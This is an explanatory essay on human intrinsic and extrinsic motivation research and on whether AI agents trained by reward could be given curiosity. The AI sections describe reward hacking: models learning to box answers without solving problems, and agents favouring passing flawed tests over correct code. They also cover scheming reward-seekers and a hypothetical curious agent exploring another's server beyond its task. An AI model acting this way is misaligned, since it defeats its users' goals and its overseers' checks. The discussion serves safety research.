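# Intrinsic and extrinsic motivation in people, and whether AI agents could be given an interest in novelty

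## What intrinsic and extrinsic mean for people and for machines

Intrinsic motivation is doing something because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable. Extrinsic motivation is doing something for a separate outcome, such as money, a grade or approval. A student who reads a history book for the grade has an extrinsic motive, and a classmate who reads it because the period interests her has an intrinsic one. They may put in the same hours and earn the same mark, but they respond differently when circumstances change. If someone leaks the exam questions, the student who wants the grade has a reason to stop reading, while the interested student can carry on as before. But the interested student may skip a dull chapter that the other student reads for the grade.

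Developers train many of today's AI systems on scores. A person or a program grades what the system does, and training makes highly graded behaviour more common. Sometimes a system gets a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Some people argue that an AI motivated by interest, particularly in novelty (things unlike its past experience), would have less reason to do this. The comparison with the two students is imperfect because psychologists and computer scientists mean different things by "intrinsic", and a training score does not affect a machine in quite the same way that a grade affects a student.

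### From puzzles without food to a theory of interest

For much of the twentieth century, the leading theories of motivation did not treat interest as a motive. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner defined reinforcement as an event outside a behaviour that makes it more frequent. If an animal seemed to do something for its own sake, Skinner's followers assumed that nobody had yet found the reinforcement. Clark Hull traced reinforcement to four bodily needs (food, water, sex and the avoidance of pain) and predicted that animals would repeat whatever relieved those needs.

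*A History of Human Motivation Theories* (Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019) describes animal experiments that challenged both views. In 1930 Nissen observed rats crossing an electrified grid to reach an unfamiliar part of a maze. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that monkeys kept working at mechanical puzzles without being offered food, and the title of his report contains the first scientific use of the term "intrinsic motivation". Butler found that rhesus monkeys would learn to solve discrimination problems when the only reward was a look at their surroundings. Montgomery found that well-fed rats preferred exploring a maze to returning to their nest.

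Hull's successors tried to reconcile his theory with exploration. Some suggested that novelty frightens animals and exploring relieves the fear, but frightened animals explored less, and Harlow's animals looked excited. Others suggested that animals explore because exploring has led to food in the past, but young animals explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that link. Other researchers named new drives, including an exploratory drive and a boredom-avoidance drive, but none of these came from a bodily deficit, as Hull's definition of a drive required.

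In 1959 Robert White proposed instead that animals and people have an inborn tendency to take satisfaction in producing effects and developing their abilities, and that play and curiosity are expressions of it. He called the underlying need competence. Daniel Berlyne studied why some things attract curiosity and others do not. He attributed the difference to properties that depend on comparison, such as surprise, complexity, and the novelty of a pattern relative to what the observer has already seen.

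Berlyne also classified curiosity in two ways, summarised in Kidd and Hayden's *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity* (2015). Perceptual curiosity draws an animal towards new stimuli and fades with exposure, while epistemic curiosity is a desire for knowledge. Specific curiosity seeks one missing piece of information, as when a monkey works at a puzzle, while diversive curiosity is a general appetite for stimulation, as when a rat wanders into the unfamiliar arm of a maze. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan later based a definition for robots on Berlyne's theory. The choice of theory matters because an agent built on White's idea would practise a half-learned skill, while one built on novelty alone might drop the skill as soon as something newer came along.

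### Needs, pressure and values

Edward Deci tested the question in experiments with people in the early 1970s and found that some rewards lower people's later interest in an activity, which psychologists call the undermining effect. He and Richard Ryan later developed self-determination theory, now the best-known account of intrinsic motivation. According to the theory, people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting by one's own choice), competence (being effective) and relatedness (belonging with other people). Interest in an activity depends mostly on autonomy and competence. Praise for good work tends to raise interest, but only if the person also feels that they chose the work freely.

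Ryan and Deci (2000), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations*, add that interest depends on both the person and the task, since nobody finds every task interesting and no task interests everyone. Much of what people do doesn't interest them, and for these activities Ryan and Deci describe a range of extrinsic motives that differ in how fully the person endorses them. A child who does homework only because his parents will otherwise punish him is at the pressured end of the range, called external regulation. A child who does it to avoid feeling guilty is putting the pressure on himself (introjection). A boy who memorises spelling lists because he wants to write well has accepted the reason as his own (identification). If that reason also fits with his other values, Ryan and Deci call it integration.

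Internalisation is the process by which a person comes to hold a rule imposed from outside as their own value. It does not make the activity itself enjoyable. The boy with the spelling lists still has an extrinsic motive, because he wants to write, not to memorise. People don't all move through the range in order. They can start at any point on it, and someone who valued a task can move back along it under a controlling boss.

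Some of the evidence for this picture is correlational. In 1989, Ryan and Connell asked elementary school children why they did their schoolwork, and reasons close together on the range correlated more strongly than distant ones, as the theory predicts. Children who worked under external pressure showed less interest and effort and more often blamed the teacher when things went badly. Working out of guilt or pride was associated with more effort, but also with more anxiety. A survey like this cannot rule out that children who do badly are put under more pressure as a result. A 1994 experiment by Deci and colleagues provides stronger evidence of cause. People internalised a boring task more when they were given a meaningful reason for it and some choice in how to approach it. Under controlling instructions they internalised it less, and when they did, they tended to stop at introjection.

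This part of the theory complicates the case for building curious machines. A surgeon who counts the instruments before closing a wound need not find counting interesting, but the patient depends on the surgeon caring about the result. Much of what people want from an AI system seems more like counting the instruments than like reading for pleasure.

### How training by reward works

Reinforcement learning is training in which actions followed by a higher numerical reward become more likely. An agent (here, a program that chooses actions) observes its situation and acts. A reward function, which is usually another program, turns what happened into a number. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that the actions that preceded high numbers become more probable in similar situations, and the cycle repeats many times over. What the algorithm tries to increase is the expected value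 of a sum over time,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less.

Developers first train language models to predict text, and only afterwards have them write answers for a reward function to score. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes two ways to get such a function. Developers can write it by hand, or they can train a second neural network to predict how a human would rate an answer. They can also combine the two. For example, a coding agent might receive one point for each test its program passes, plus the second network's predicted rating.

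The algorithm raises whatever part of the reward the model can earn. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives an example in which a model was rewarded both for solving mathematics problems correctly and for putting its answers in a box. If the problems are too hard for the model, it learns only to box its answers, so its format score climbs to the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) notes that biologists trace the source of an animal's motivation to evolution across generations. Evolution produced animals that explore without an engineer writing a reward function for them, which is one reason researchers look to animal curiosity for ideas.

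### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

In machine learning, "intrinsic" usually describes where a reward comes from. A program computes an intrinsic reward from the agent's own experience, such as its surprise, rather than from success at a task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines this strictly, allowing the calculation to use only what the agent observes during its lifetime. Under that definition, a point for entering a room unlike any earlier room would be intrinsic, but a point for standing on a square that only the programmer knows to be special would not.

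Knowing where a reward is calculated is not enough to tell intrinsic from extrinsic motivation. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a model that divides the agent's surroundings into external and internal parts, with every reward coming from the internal part. *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies the same split to a parent's praise, where the words come from outside but a mechanism in the child's body turns them into a reward. By this standard, the student who works for approval is also motivated by internal reward. In *On what motivates us*, Morris, Grehl and colleagues (2022) likewise describe intrinsically and extrinsically motivated behaviour as computationally similar, since both pursue reward and avoid punishment. A reward resembles interest when it depends on something like surprise or learning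 rather than on somebody's judgment.

Philosophers, and many writers on AI safety, use "intrinsic" for something that an agent wants as an end and not as a means. Curiosity is not always intrinsic in this sense. A gambler who pays to learn the odds before betting wants the information only because it helps him make money. This usefulness for another goal is called the value of information. A motive can also be intrinsic without resembling interest. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses models that "intrinsically value" doing well by the standards of their training process. Such a model would want the score as an end in itself, like a student who cares only about grades, and its motive would still count as intrinsic.

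Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix ends, which people want for their own sake, with means, which people believe will help achieve those ends. For example, an engineer might add a novelty bonus because exploring usually helps an agent finish its task. The engineer values novelty as a means, but training still reinforces novelty-seeking.

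Experimental psychologists often measure intrinsic motivation by whether people keep doing a task when nobody rewards them. In the standard free-choice test, people work on a task such as a puzzle, some for a reward and some without one. The experimenter then tells them the work is over and leaves them alone with the puzzle and other things to do. The experimenter takes more time spent on the puzzle as a sign of greater intrinsic motivation.

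That test does not carry over easily to machines. The reward function for a language model typically operates only during training. Once a company puts the model to use, the model's habits do not fade, because it has stopped learning. A model that learned to put answers in boxes for points will keep doing so after the points stop. So although persistence without reward is decent evidence of interest in a person, in a trained model it may show only that the training worked.

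### What training rewards and what the trained agent wants

Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that an agent trained on reward need not want reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the tidying, and those were probably about rubbish and bins. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but nothing so far has given it a reason to care about the button. Turner compares this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but did not make that people's overriding aim. Decades earlier, Skinner made a similar point about animals, which repeat what was reinforced in the past and need not act in order to get reinforcement.

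Several goals can therefore fit the same training. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a target, and the target is always the one red object in the room, then training equally favours wanting the target, wanting red things and wanting reward. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) formalises this with the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the agent's behaviour on the training data is optimal. That set can include many functions besides θ\*, the one used in training, and the best actions under each may be quite different once the agent meets something new.

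Researchers disagree about how likely an agent is to end up wanting reward itself. Carlsmith treats this outcome as a substantive hypothesis that the training process does not settle, but thinks it natural to expect goals close to reward. In a follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner has since withdrawn the argument that an agent will form its goals before it has any notion of reward. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning can strengthen thoughts about reward that are already present. Turner still predicts that a model will not spontaneously become a pure reward-seeker.

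*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a December 2025 essay, treats training as selection among motives according to the behaviour they cause. If some of a coding agent's tests contain errors, an agent that wants to write correct code will lose points on them, while one that wants to pass tests will not. Training then favours the agent that wants to pass tests, although no one intended that. Curiosity could be selected against in the same way. If an agent spends effort on interesting questions that earn no points, continued training on the score will tend to weaken its interest in them. From outside, this would look like the undermining effect, but the cause would be different, since the agent wouldn't need to feel controlled.

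It also follows that adding a novelty reward to training may not produce an agent that cares about novelty. The agent might instead have picked up habits that happened to lead to new things in its training environment but don't elsewhere. Watching it in training won't show which it learned. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a sequel to the selection essay, warns that identical behaviour in training can have radically different results in use, depending on the motive behind it. Kidd and Hayden describe the same difficulty with animals. Butler's monkey, which worked for a view of the room, may have been curious or may have expected to see something useful. The informative experiments are those in which the possible motives would lead to different behaviour, as they do for the two students when the exam is leaked.

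### Two questions about safety

We need evidence on whether an interest in novelty would reduce the gaming of scores. "Gaming" could mean either of two phenomena, and *Confusion around the term reward hacking* shows that people use "reward hacking" for both. In the first, a flawed reward function reinforces bad behaviour during training. In the second, a model cheats on a task that someone has just given it. An interest in the work might discourage cheating on the task but leave the flawed reward function still shaping the model. A novelty reward is also a reward function, so it can have flaws of its own to exploit.

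The evidence also has to show whether interest would create new unwanted behaviour. Kidd and Hayden note that too much curiosity contributes to distractibility in people. Ryan and Deci's account implies that interest does not help with tasks nobody finds interesting, and AI systems are given many such tasks. A curious coding agent might leave the grading program alone but still spend hours exploring someone else's server instead of making the dull repair its user asked for.

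## Experiments on how rewards change people's interest

In 1971 Edward Deci asked what happens when an experimenter pays people to do something they already enjoy and then stops paying. Psychologists who followed Skinner expected people to do it more while they were paid and then return to their earlier level. Deci suspected that they would fall below that level, because people who came to see the money as their reason for acting would lose some of their original interest.

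### Students, puzzles and headlines

In *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci (1971) reported three small experiments. In the first, 24 college students attended three sessions on different days and worked on Soma, a puzzle in which the solver fits solid pieces together to match a pictured shape. Nobody received money in the first session. In the second, the experimenter offered 12 of the students $1 for each puzzle they solved, while the other 12 worked unpaid and did not know about the payments. In the third, the experimenter told the paid students that the budget had run out, and neither group received money.

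Deci measured interest with an early version of the free-choice test, held during an eight-minute break in the middle of each session. An observer behind a one-way mirror timed how long each student spent on the puzzles. The paid students spent more time on them than the control group in the break on the paid day, but less in the last break. *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Lavorata, 2013) reports that between the first and last breaks, the paid group's puzzle time fell by 77.6 seconds relative to the control group's, or about a sixth of the break.

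Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico (2019), in *Beyond Reinforcement*, call this result only marginally significant, meaning that chance would produce a gap this large more often than researchers usually accept. Richard Ryan built self-determination theory with Deci, so they have no motive to play the result down. They add that a leading journal would probably not publish the original paper today.

Deci ran his second experiment at a college newspaper, where two teams of four people wrote headlines. After four weeks of ordinary work, one team was paid 50 cents a headline for three weeks. The unpaid team kept getting faster, while the team that had lost its pay hardly improved and tended to miss more shifts. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, which is doubtful because a writer who enjoys headlines might spend longer on them. Also, with only one team in each condition, any other difference between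 the teams could explain the result.

The third experiment used the puzzles again, with 24 students, but replaced money with praise. When students in the praised group solved a puzzle, the experimenter told them that many others had failed to. When they didn't solve it, the experimenter said it was a hard one and they had been doing well. Over the three sessions, interest fell in the control group but held up in the praised group.

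Deci followed these with simpler experiments in 1972. Each student came once, worked under one randomly chosen condition and then had a free period. As before, paying students for each puzzle they solved reduced the time they spent on puzzles afterwards, but paying them just for turning up did not. So the effect seemed to depend on what students had to do to get the money. Praise increased interest among men but not among women, which Deci had not predicted.

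### Children and a certificate

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) ran the other founding experiment at a nursery school on the Stanford campus. They randomly assigned 69 children, aged 40 to 64 months, to three groups. The first group agreed to draw to win a "good player" certificate. The second group drew and then received the certificate as a surprise. The third group drew and got nothing.

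Days later, the researchers gave the children a free period with drawing materials available and watched through a one-way mirror. According to Lavorata, children who had drawn for a promised certificate spent 8.59% of this time drawing, compared with 16.73% for children who never received one. Children who got a surprise certificate showed no such drop.

The surprise group makes this a better experiment than Deci's first one. Children in both award groups drew, took home the same certificate and had no prospect of another. If getting a prize made ordinary drawing seem dull by comparison, both groups should have lost interest. But only the children who expected the certificate drew less later, and only they could have been drawing to get it.

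Both experiments measured behaviour after the reward had ended, because a person who is still earning may be working for the money, out of interest, or for both reasons. Deci and the followers of Skinner also made different predictions about this period. But the measure has weaknesses. Deci's breaks came in the middle of a session, so some students may have kept practising to do well in the second half. Students paid for each puzzle may also solve more puzzles and be tired of them by the time the pay stops.

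Ryan and colleagues describe a later experiment in which Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) found the same pattern in helping as in play. When an adult dropped something, toddlers of about 20 months helped nearly 90% of the time. The experimenters then gave some toddlers nothing for helping, thanked others mildly, and gave the rest a cube that worked a jingling toy. When the toddlers next had a chance to help, those who had earned cubes helped less often than the others. If rewards can weaken helpfulness as well as interest in a puzzle, the effect also matters for tasks that people do because they care about the result.

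### Why an offer might reduce interest

Lepper and his colleagues explained their result with self-perception theory, developed by the psychologist Daryl Bem. The theory holds that people often work out why they did something by looking at the circumstances, as an onlooker would. A girl who draws without expecting a prize concludes that she likes drawing, but if she draws to earn a certificate, she can attribute her drawing to the certificate and gives less weight to her own liking for it. The name "overjustification" refers to her having more reasons than she needs to explain why she drew.

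On this account, a reward reduces interest only if people have it in mind while they work, and an experiment by Ross in 1975 supported this. Asking people what they believe has given weaker support. Kruglanski, Alon and Lewis (1972) found that rewards reduced fifth-graders' interest in some games. But when they asked the children a week later why they had played, only 2 of the 36 rewarded children mentioned the reward. The children may have inferred that they played for the reward without being able to report it, but it is hard to believe that a 20-month-old reasons this way.

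Deci's explanation is cognitive evaluation theory, which later became part of self-determination theory. In this theory, a reward has a controlling side, which makes people feel that someone else is directing their behaviour, and an informative side, which shows them how well they are doing. A dollar per puzzle is mostly controlling, so it should lower interest. Sincere praise should raise interest because it is mostly informative. Money for turning up should make little difference because it doesn't depend on what the person does during the task.

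The theory also predicts that the same kind of reward can help or harm interest depending on how people receive it. Ryan, Mims and Koestner (1983) found that praise raised interest when the experimenter gave it as information, but not when the wording was controlling. Researchers at Southern Methodist University had 188 women play a word game and varied what their pay depended on. When pay depended on how well they played, women who were told they had played well went on playing longer than those who were told they had played badly. When pay depended only on how much they played, the women who were told they had played badly went on longer.

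Other findings fit the theory less well. In some experiments, people's interest changed without any change in how controlled or competent they felt, although those feelings are supposed to cause the change. The theory can also be hard to refute, because nearly every reward both controls and informs. To test it, researchers have to decide beforehand which effect will be stronger. Ryan and his colleagues did this in 1983 by classifying rewards according to what a person must do to get them.

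Economists call the same phenomenon crowding out, and Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole proposed a different cause for it in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003). In their model, the person offering the reward knows something about the task that the worker doesn't, so the offer is evidence about what the task is like.

An invented example shows how this works. A museum curator wants a volunteer to catalogue a box of photographs, and the finished catalogue is worth £10 to her. Half of the boxes are pleasant, and the volunteer would get £6 worth of enjoyment from one. The other half are tedious and would cost him £4 worth of annoyance. The curator has looked in the box, but the volunteer hasn't. If the box is tedious, there is an 80% chance that a colleague will warn him. The curator's choices work out as follows:

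- If the box is pleasant, she offers no bonus. The volunteer agrees anyway, and she gains the full £10.
- If the box is tedious and she offers no bonus, he agrees only if nobody has warned him. Her expected gain is 0.2 × £10 = £2.
- If the box is tedious and she offers a £4 bonus, he agrees whether or not he has had a warning. Her gain is £10 − £4 = £6.

So the curator pays for tedious boxes and not for pleasant ones. A volunteer who understands this will take a bonus as a sign that the box is tedious. If the curator offers £4, he values the work itself at −£4. He does it because the bonus just covers the annoyance, but he would not do another box like it for nothing. A volunteer who gets no offer expects £6 of enjoyment, so he has reason to continue. The bonus therefore raises effort on the day and is associated with lower effort later, as in the experiments. In a real experiment the researcher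 picks the paid group at random, so the offer contains no information about the task, though the participants may not know that.

If this explanation is right, interest should fall as soon as someone offers the reward, before any work begins. It should fall only slightly for people who already know the task, or who know that the payer has no inside information. The model therefore fits Deci's first experiment poorly, because the students had spent a whole session on the puzzles before anyone mentioned money.

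Woolley and Fishbach (2021), whose work is summarised in *The role of rewards in motivation* (Bardach and Murayama, 2025), tested how people respond to the offer of a reward. People who heard that they would get a bonus for their next task inferred that it would be less pleasant, as the model predicts. But when they did the task, they enjoyed it more than people who expected no bonus. People do seem to make the inference, then, but experience can overturn it. This explanation would apply to a language model more easily than one based on feeling controlled, because it requires only a conclusion drawn from an offer, not feelings.

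### Rewards as a way into interest

Kou Murayama's reward-learning framework starts from what intrinsic and extrinsic motivation have in common. When people notice a gap in their knowledge, they expect that filling it will feel good. They look for the answer, enjoy finding it and become more likely to look again. As they learn more, they notice further gaps, value the subject more and find new material easier to follow. This leads to more learning, so interest can sustain itself for years.

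Bardach and Murayama argue that a reward can start the loop by getting an unmotivated learner to begin. A boy who opens a book about Rome to earn a sticker may find that he wants to know what happened next. Once he is interested, a prominent reward can do harm by drawing his attention away from the pleasure of learning and making him wonder why he is reading.

Self-determination theory does not allow for this change from an extrinsic motive into interest. Murayama's framework also predicts that the same reward will help people who are bored by a task and harm those who enjoy it. A 2001 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of others) by Judy Cameron and colleagues gives this some support, as it found that rewards raised interest in tasks that people had found dull. Clay and colleagues (2022) found that people rewarded for mental effort were then more willing to take on demanding tasks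 that paid nothing extra. But Bardach and Murayama acknowledge that there is still little direct evidence for the central idea that working for a reward turns into interest over time.

Strong interest in one task may also hurt performance on others. Shin and Grant (2019) found that employees who were extremely interested in one of their tasks performed worse, on average, on the rest. In a follow-up study, people who started with a very interesting task did worse on a second task only if that task was uninteresting, probably because a dull task feels duller after an absorbing one. Curious machines might have the same weakness.

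### Reward signals in the brain

Murayama, Matsumoto, Izuma and Matsumoto (2010) looked for the undermining effect in brain activity. Participants in a brain scanner played a stopwatch game that tested reaction time and that most people enjoy. Half of them knew they would earn money for each success. The others received a comparable sum afterwards as a surprise. Everyone then had a free period outside the scanner, when they could keep playing. In a second session, nobody could earn anything.

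The researchers focused on the striatum and the midbrain, parts of a network that responds to rewards. As Ryan and colleagues describe the results, success produced more activity there than failure did in both groups, so winning was rewarding even without money. In the first session, the response was stronger in people playing for money than in the surprise group, but in the second session it was weaker. The people who had played for money also played less in the free periods, and people with less activity in these regions tended to play least.

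So the change is not limited to what people say or how they want to appear. The brain seems to value winning the game less after payment ends. The scans don't show why, since people would show this pattern if they inferred that they had been playing for the money, if they felt controlled, or if they were disappointed that the game no longer paid.

### The dispute over the averages

By the 1990s there were enough experiments to pool. Cameron and Pierce (1994) did this and concluded that undermining was minimal and mattered little for educational policy. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards*, pooled 128 studies and found a substantial undermining effect.

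Both teams measured effects with Cohen's d, which is the rewarded group's average minus the control group's, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread between individuals). A negative value means that rewards reduced interest. In the 1999 analysis, the effect on time spent on the task in the free period was −0.40 when people were rewarded for working on it, −0.36 for finishing it and −0.28 for doing it well. At −0.40, the average rewarded person spends less time on the task than roughly two-thirds of unrewarded people. Positive feedback raised college students' interest but not children's.

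The two sides disagreed about the handling of the data as well as the theory. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, called Cameron and Pierce's 1994 analysis seriously flawed and its conclusions incorrect. One complaint was that Cameron and Pierce had discarded about a fifth of the effects. Deci's team also found wrong numbers and misclassified experiments in a 1996 article in which Eisenberger and Cameron had called undermining a myth. Another issue is whether to count experiments with dull tasks. People have little interest to lose in such tasks, so including them pulls the average effect towards zero.

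Cameron and her colleagues did not give way. In their 2001 meta-analysis, rewards for good performance either raised interest or made no difference. Ryan and colleagues treat the 1999 analysis as having settled the matter, but they belong to one of the two camps. Lehtivuori (2023), in *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, who had no part in the original quarrel, describes the field as still without a consensus. This newer meta-analysis covers 142 randomised laboratory experiments and separates what people did in the free period from how interested they said they were:

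| Type of reward | Effect on time spent in the free period (d) | Effect on self-reported interest (d) |
|---|---|---|
| For working on the task | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| For finishing the task | −0.48 | no clear effect |
| For doing the task well | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| A surprise afterwards | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Not tied to the task | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Positive feedback | +0.33 | +0.26 |

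The figures for behaviour are close to those from 1999 and fit cognitive evaluation theory well. Rewards that depend on doing the task reduce the time people later spend on it, positive feedback increases that time, and unexpected or unconditional rewards make little difference. The third column is harder to explain because people who earned a reward for doing well spent less of their free time on the task but said they enjoyed it slightly more. If the free period measured only enjoyment, the two results should agree. Some of these people may have liked the task as much as ever but felt they had finished with it.

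### Small samples and a cookie tasting

Pooling experiments helps little if the experiments are unreliable. *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation* (Calder, 1975) raised problems with Deci's methods four years after the first paper. *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?* (Esteves-Sorenson and Broce, 2022) reviewed more than 100 tests of how pay affects enjoyable activities, in which the typical sample was 15 people.

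Experiments that small often miss real effects. When one does find a significant effect, it tends to overestimate its size, because only an unusually large difference reaches significance in a small sample. If journals mostly publish significant results, the average published effect will be too large. Lehtivuori pooled only published, peer-reviewed articles, so the new meta-analysis could have this problem too.

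Esteves-Sorenson and Broce also noticed that researchers could choose which measure to report. Someone who spends less time on puzzles might still solve just as many by working faster. In that case, an experimenter who reports time will conclude that pay did harm, while one who reports output or speed will not. None of the tests they reviewed reported all three measures.

They then ran their own experiment, which Esteves-Sorenson describes in an interview with Madrian, *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*. People volunteered to taste and rate cookies for a market research team, without knowing they were in a study. Their only compensation was more cookies. At the start of the first session, some learned they would also get 75 cents for each cookie they rated. At the start of the second, this group learned that the payments had ended. The control group never received any money.

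While they were being paid, tasters rated 62% more cookies than the control group and worked 29% faster. After the pay stopped, they still rated slightly more cookies and worked faster than the control group. They spent a little less time on the task, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance. Another group knew from the start that only the first session would be paid, and paying them did no harm either.

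This is good evidence that introducing pay and then withdrawing it does not always undermine interest. It is weaker evidence against Deci, because the volunteers still had a job to do in the second tasting session, whereas Deci's students were on a break. Tasting cookies also appeals to appetite more than curiosity, and thinking about why they eat sugar is unlikely to make people lose interest in it.

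After the payments unexpectedly ended, the paid tasters' ratings seemed to become sloppier, although Esteves-Sorenson and Broce call this evidence more speculative. They suggest that people who expected money and didn't get it may have lost morale or retaliated. That could also account for part of the drop in older experiments, including Deci's, where the experimenter announced without warning that the budget had run out. This explanation can't account for why toddlers who had earned cubes helped less, unless they also felt cheated.

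Other recent results are mixed. Bardach and Murayama cite a 2022 analysis by Bitter and colleagues, who combined two studies and found that taking away pay lowered intrinsic motivation, while taking away game elements such as points did not. The difference between the two was not statistically significant, so it is too early to conclude that points are safer than money. FORRT's *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that in 2024 Holzmeister and colleagues successfully replicated a 2017 experiment by Chao on how incentives can discourage donors. That supports crowding out in general, but giving to charity differs from playing with a puzzle, and the experiment did not include a free-choice period.

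### From a free period to a school career

Random assignment lets all these experimenters conclude that the reward caused the change, rather than that people who seek rewards were less interested to begin with. But this conclusion applies only to short-term changes, because most of the experiments measured interest within minutes or days. Deci's newspaper study was unusual in following people into the next semester, but it had only eight participants. Bardach and Murayama point out that an interest that takes months to develop could respond to rewards quite differently.

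Schools and employers also rarely create the situation studied in the laboratory, where rewards stop and researchers time how long people freely continue the activity. A pupil may receive grades for 12 years without ever being in that situation. Lehtivuori found no overall link between rewards and intrinsic motivation in workplace studies, and gives several reasons why these might differ from experiments. Employees usually describe their interest in the whole job rather than one task, they answer while they are still being paid, and a bonus may arrive long after the work that earned it.

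The experiments also gave people little chance to cheat. Deci's students could earn a dollar only by solving a puzzle, and the nursery school children could get a certificate only by drawing. The researchers were measuring how long interest lasted, so they had no reason to let anyone collect the reward without doing the work. A student might still solve every puzzle honestly after losing interest in Soma, or copy the answers for enough money despite loving it.

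## Grades, pay and cheating in schools and workplaces

Pupils spend years working for grades and can often get good ones without learning anything, so schools provide some evidence on whether people who like their work are less likely to cheat at it.

### Grades and comments in twelve classrooms

Ruth Butler thought that the effect of feedback depends on where it directs a pupil's attention. A comment on the work keeps attention on the task, while a grade that ranks pupils against each other makes them think about how clever they look. She tested this in 12 Israeli fifth- and sixth-grade classes (*Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, 1988). She randomly assigned four classes to receive comments, four grades and four both. She analysed the results of 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom quarter.

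The pupils did two kinds of task. In one they made words from a set of letters, and the other tested their inventiveness, for example by asking for uses for an object. In the first session they expected no feedback. Two days later they got their work back with feedback and did new tasks, expecting feedback on those too. Three hours after that they got the second round of feedback and did a last set of tasks, which Butler's experimenters said nobody would mark.

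Each comment was one sentence long. It might tell a pupil that she had thought of quite a few correct words and could perhaps think of some longer ones. The grades ran from 40 to 99 and followed a bell curve, so some pupils had to do badly. After each session the pupils rated their interest on a scale that went up to 7:

| Feedback | School achievement | Before any feedback | Expecting more feedback | Expecting no more |
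|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | High | 6.00 | 6.33 | 6.61 |
| Comments | Low | 6.05 | 6.23 | 6.45 |
| Grades | High | 6.35 | 5.62 | 4.47 |
| Grades | Low | 6.27 | 3.52 | 4.39 |
| Both | High | 6.42 | 5.71 | 4.95 |
| Both | Low | 6.27 | 4.03 | 4.85 |

Pupils who received both grades and comments lost interest even though they had the same advice as those who received only comments, which suggests that advice alone doesn't explain why comments worked better. Their work suffered too. On the word task, high achievers who received comments raised their average score from 18.8 to 24.3 between the first and last sessions. The average fell from 19.6 to 16.5 for those who received grades, and from 19.6 to 11.8 for those who received both. When Butler asked the pupils who had received both what their feedback had been, most remembered the grade, but fewer than half could recall any of the comment.

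Grades also changed how able pupils earned their points. Long words earned two points and short words earned one. In the second session, high achievers who expected grades scored about as well as those who expected comments, but pupils expecting grades wrote more short words and fewer long ones. Nobody broke a rule, but Butler thought they were looking for the easiest way to get a good mark.

Teachers often cite this experiment as a reason to abolish grades. In *Grades Versus Comments*, Guskey (2019) objects that Butler tested only grades that rank pupils against their classmates. A grade for meeting a fixed standard might do less harm, and a comment calling someone's paper one of the worst in the class might do more. Guskey also writes that the grades harmed only low achievers, which was roughly true while pupils expected another grade. Once grading stopped, however, the high achievers were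 no more interested than the low achievers, so their earlier interest seems to have depended on expecting another grade.

The experiment's effective sample is also smaller than the number of pupils suggests, because Butler assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback but analysed the pupils as if they were independent. One restless class could have affected the results more than her statistics allow for. However, she had found something similar in an earlier study, *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler and Nisan, 1986), which compared three treatments among 261 sixth-graders. Those who received grades were less interested afterwards than those who received comments.

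### What later studies of grades found

*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) pooled the research on elementary and secondary schools. Pupils who received grades achieved more than pupils who received no feedback, but were less motivated. They achieved less and were less motivated than pupils who received comments. So a school that drops grades without replacing them might expect its pupils to be more motivated but to learn less.

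The effect of giving both grades and comments is less clear. Koenka and her colleagues found few studies of the combination, and in those, pupils did no better with both than with grades alone. But in a 1958 experiment by Page, described in Phi Delta Kappan, students who received a comment with their grade later scored higher than students who received only the grade. In a later study by Koenka of a high-stakes test, reported by Ohio State University, grades with written comments motivated students more than no feedback did.

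Some of the harm may also wear off. Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias (2025), in *Impact of Displaying Grades Vs. Not Displaying Grades on Academic Performance*, followed 99 secondary students in Madrid through four history assignments. The students always received comments and knew their teachers were grading them, but saw the grades on only two of the assignments. At first, seeing the grade lowered their performance and upset them. Both effects faded as the students got used to seeing grades. Butler's experiment lasted only two days, so it could not have detected this change.

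Fong, Patall and colleagues (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Negative Feedback on Intrinsic Motivation*, pooled 78 studies and found that negative feedback reduced interest no more than neutral feedback or none. That fits Butler's view that being ranked harms interest more than being corrected. The reward in reinforcement learning is much more like a bare grade than a comment, because a single number doesn't identify which part of the model's answer to improve.

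### Interest, pay and the quality of work

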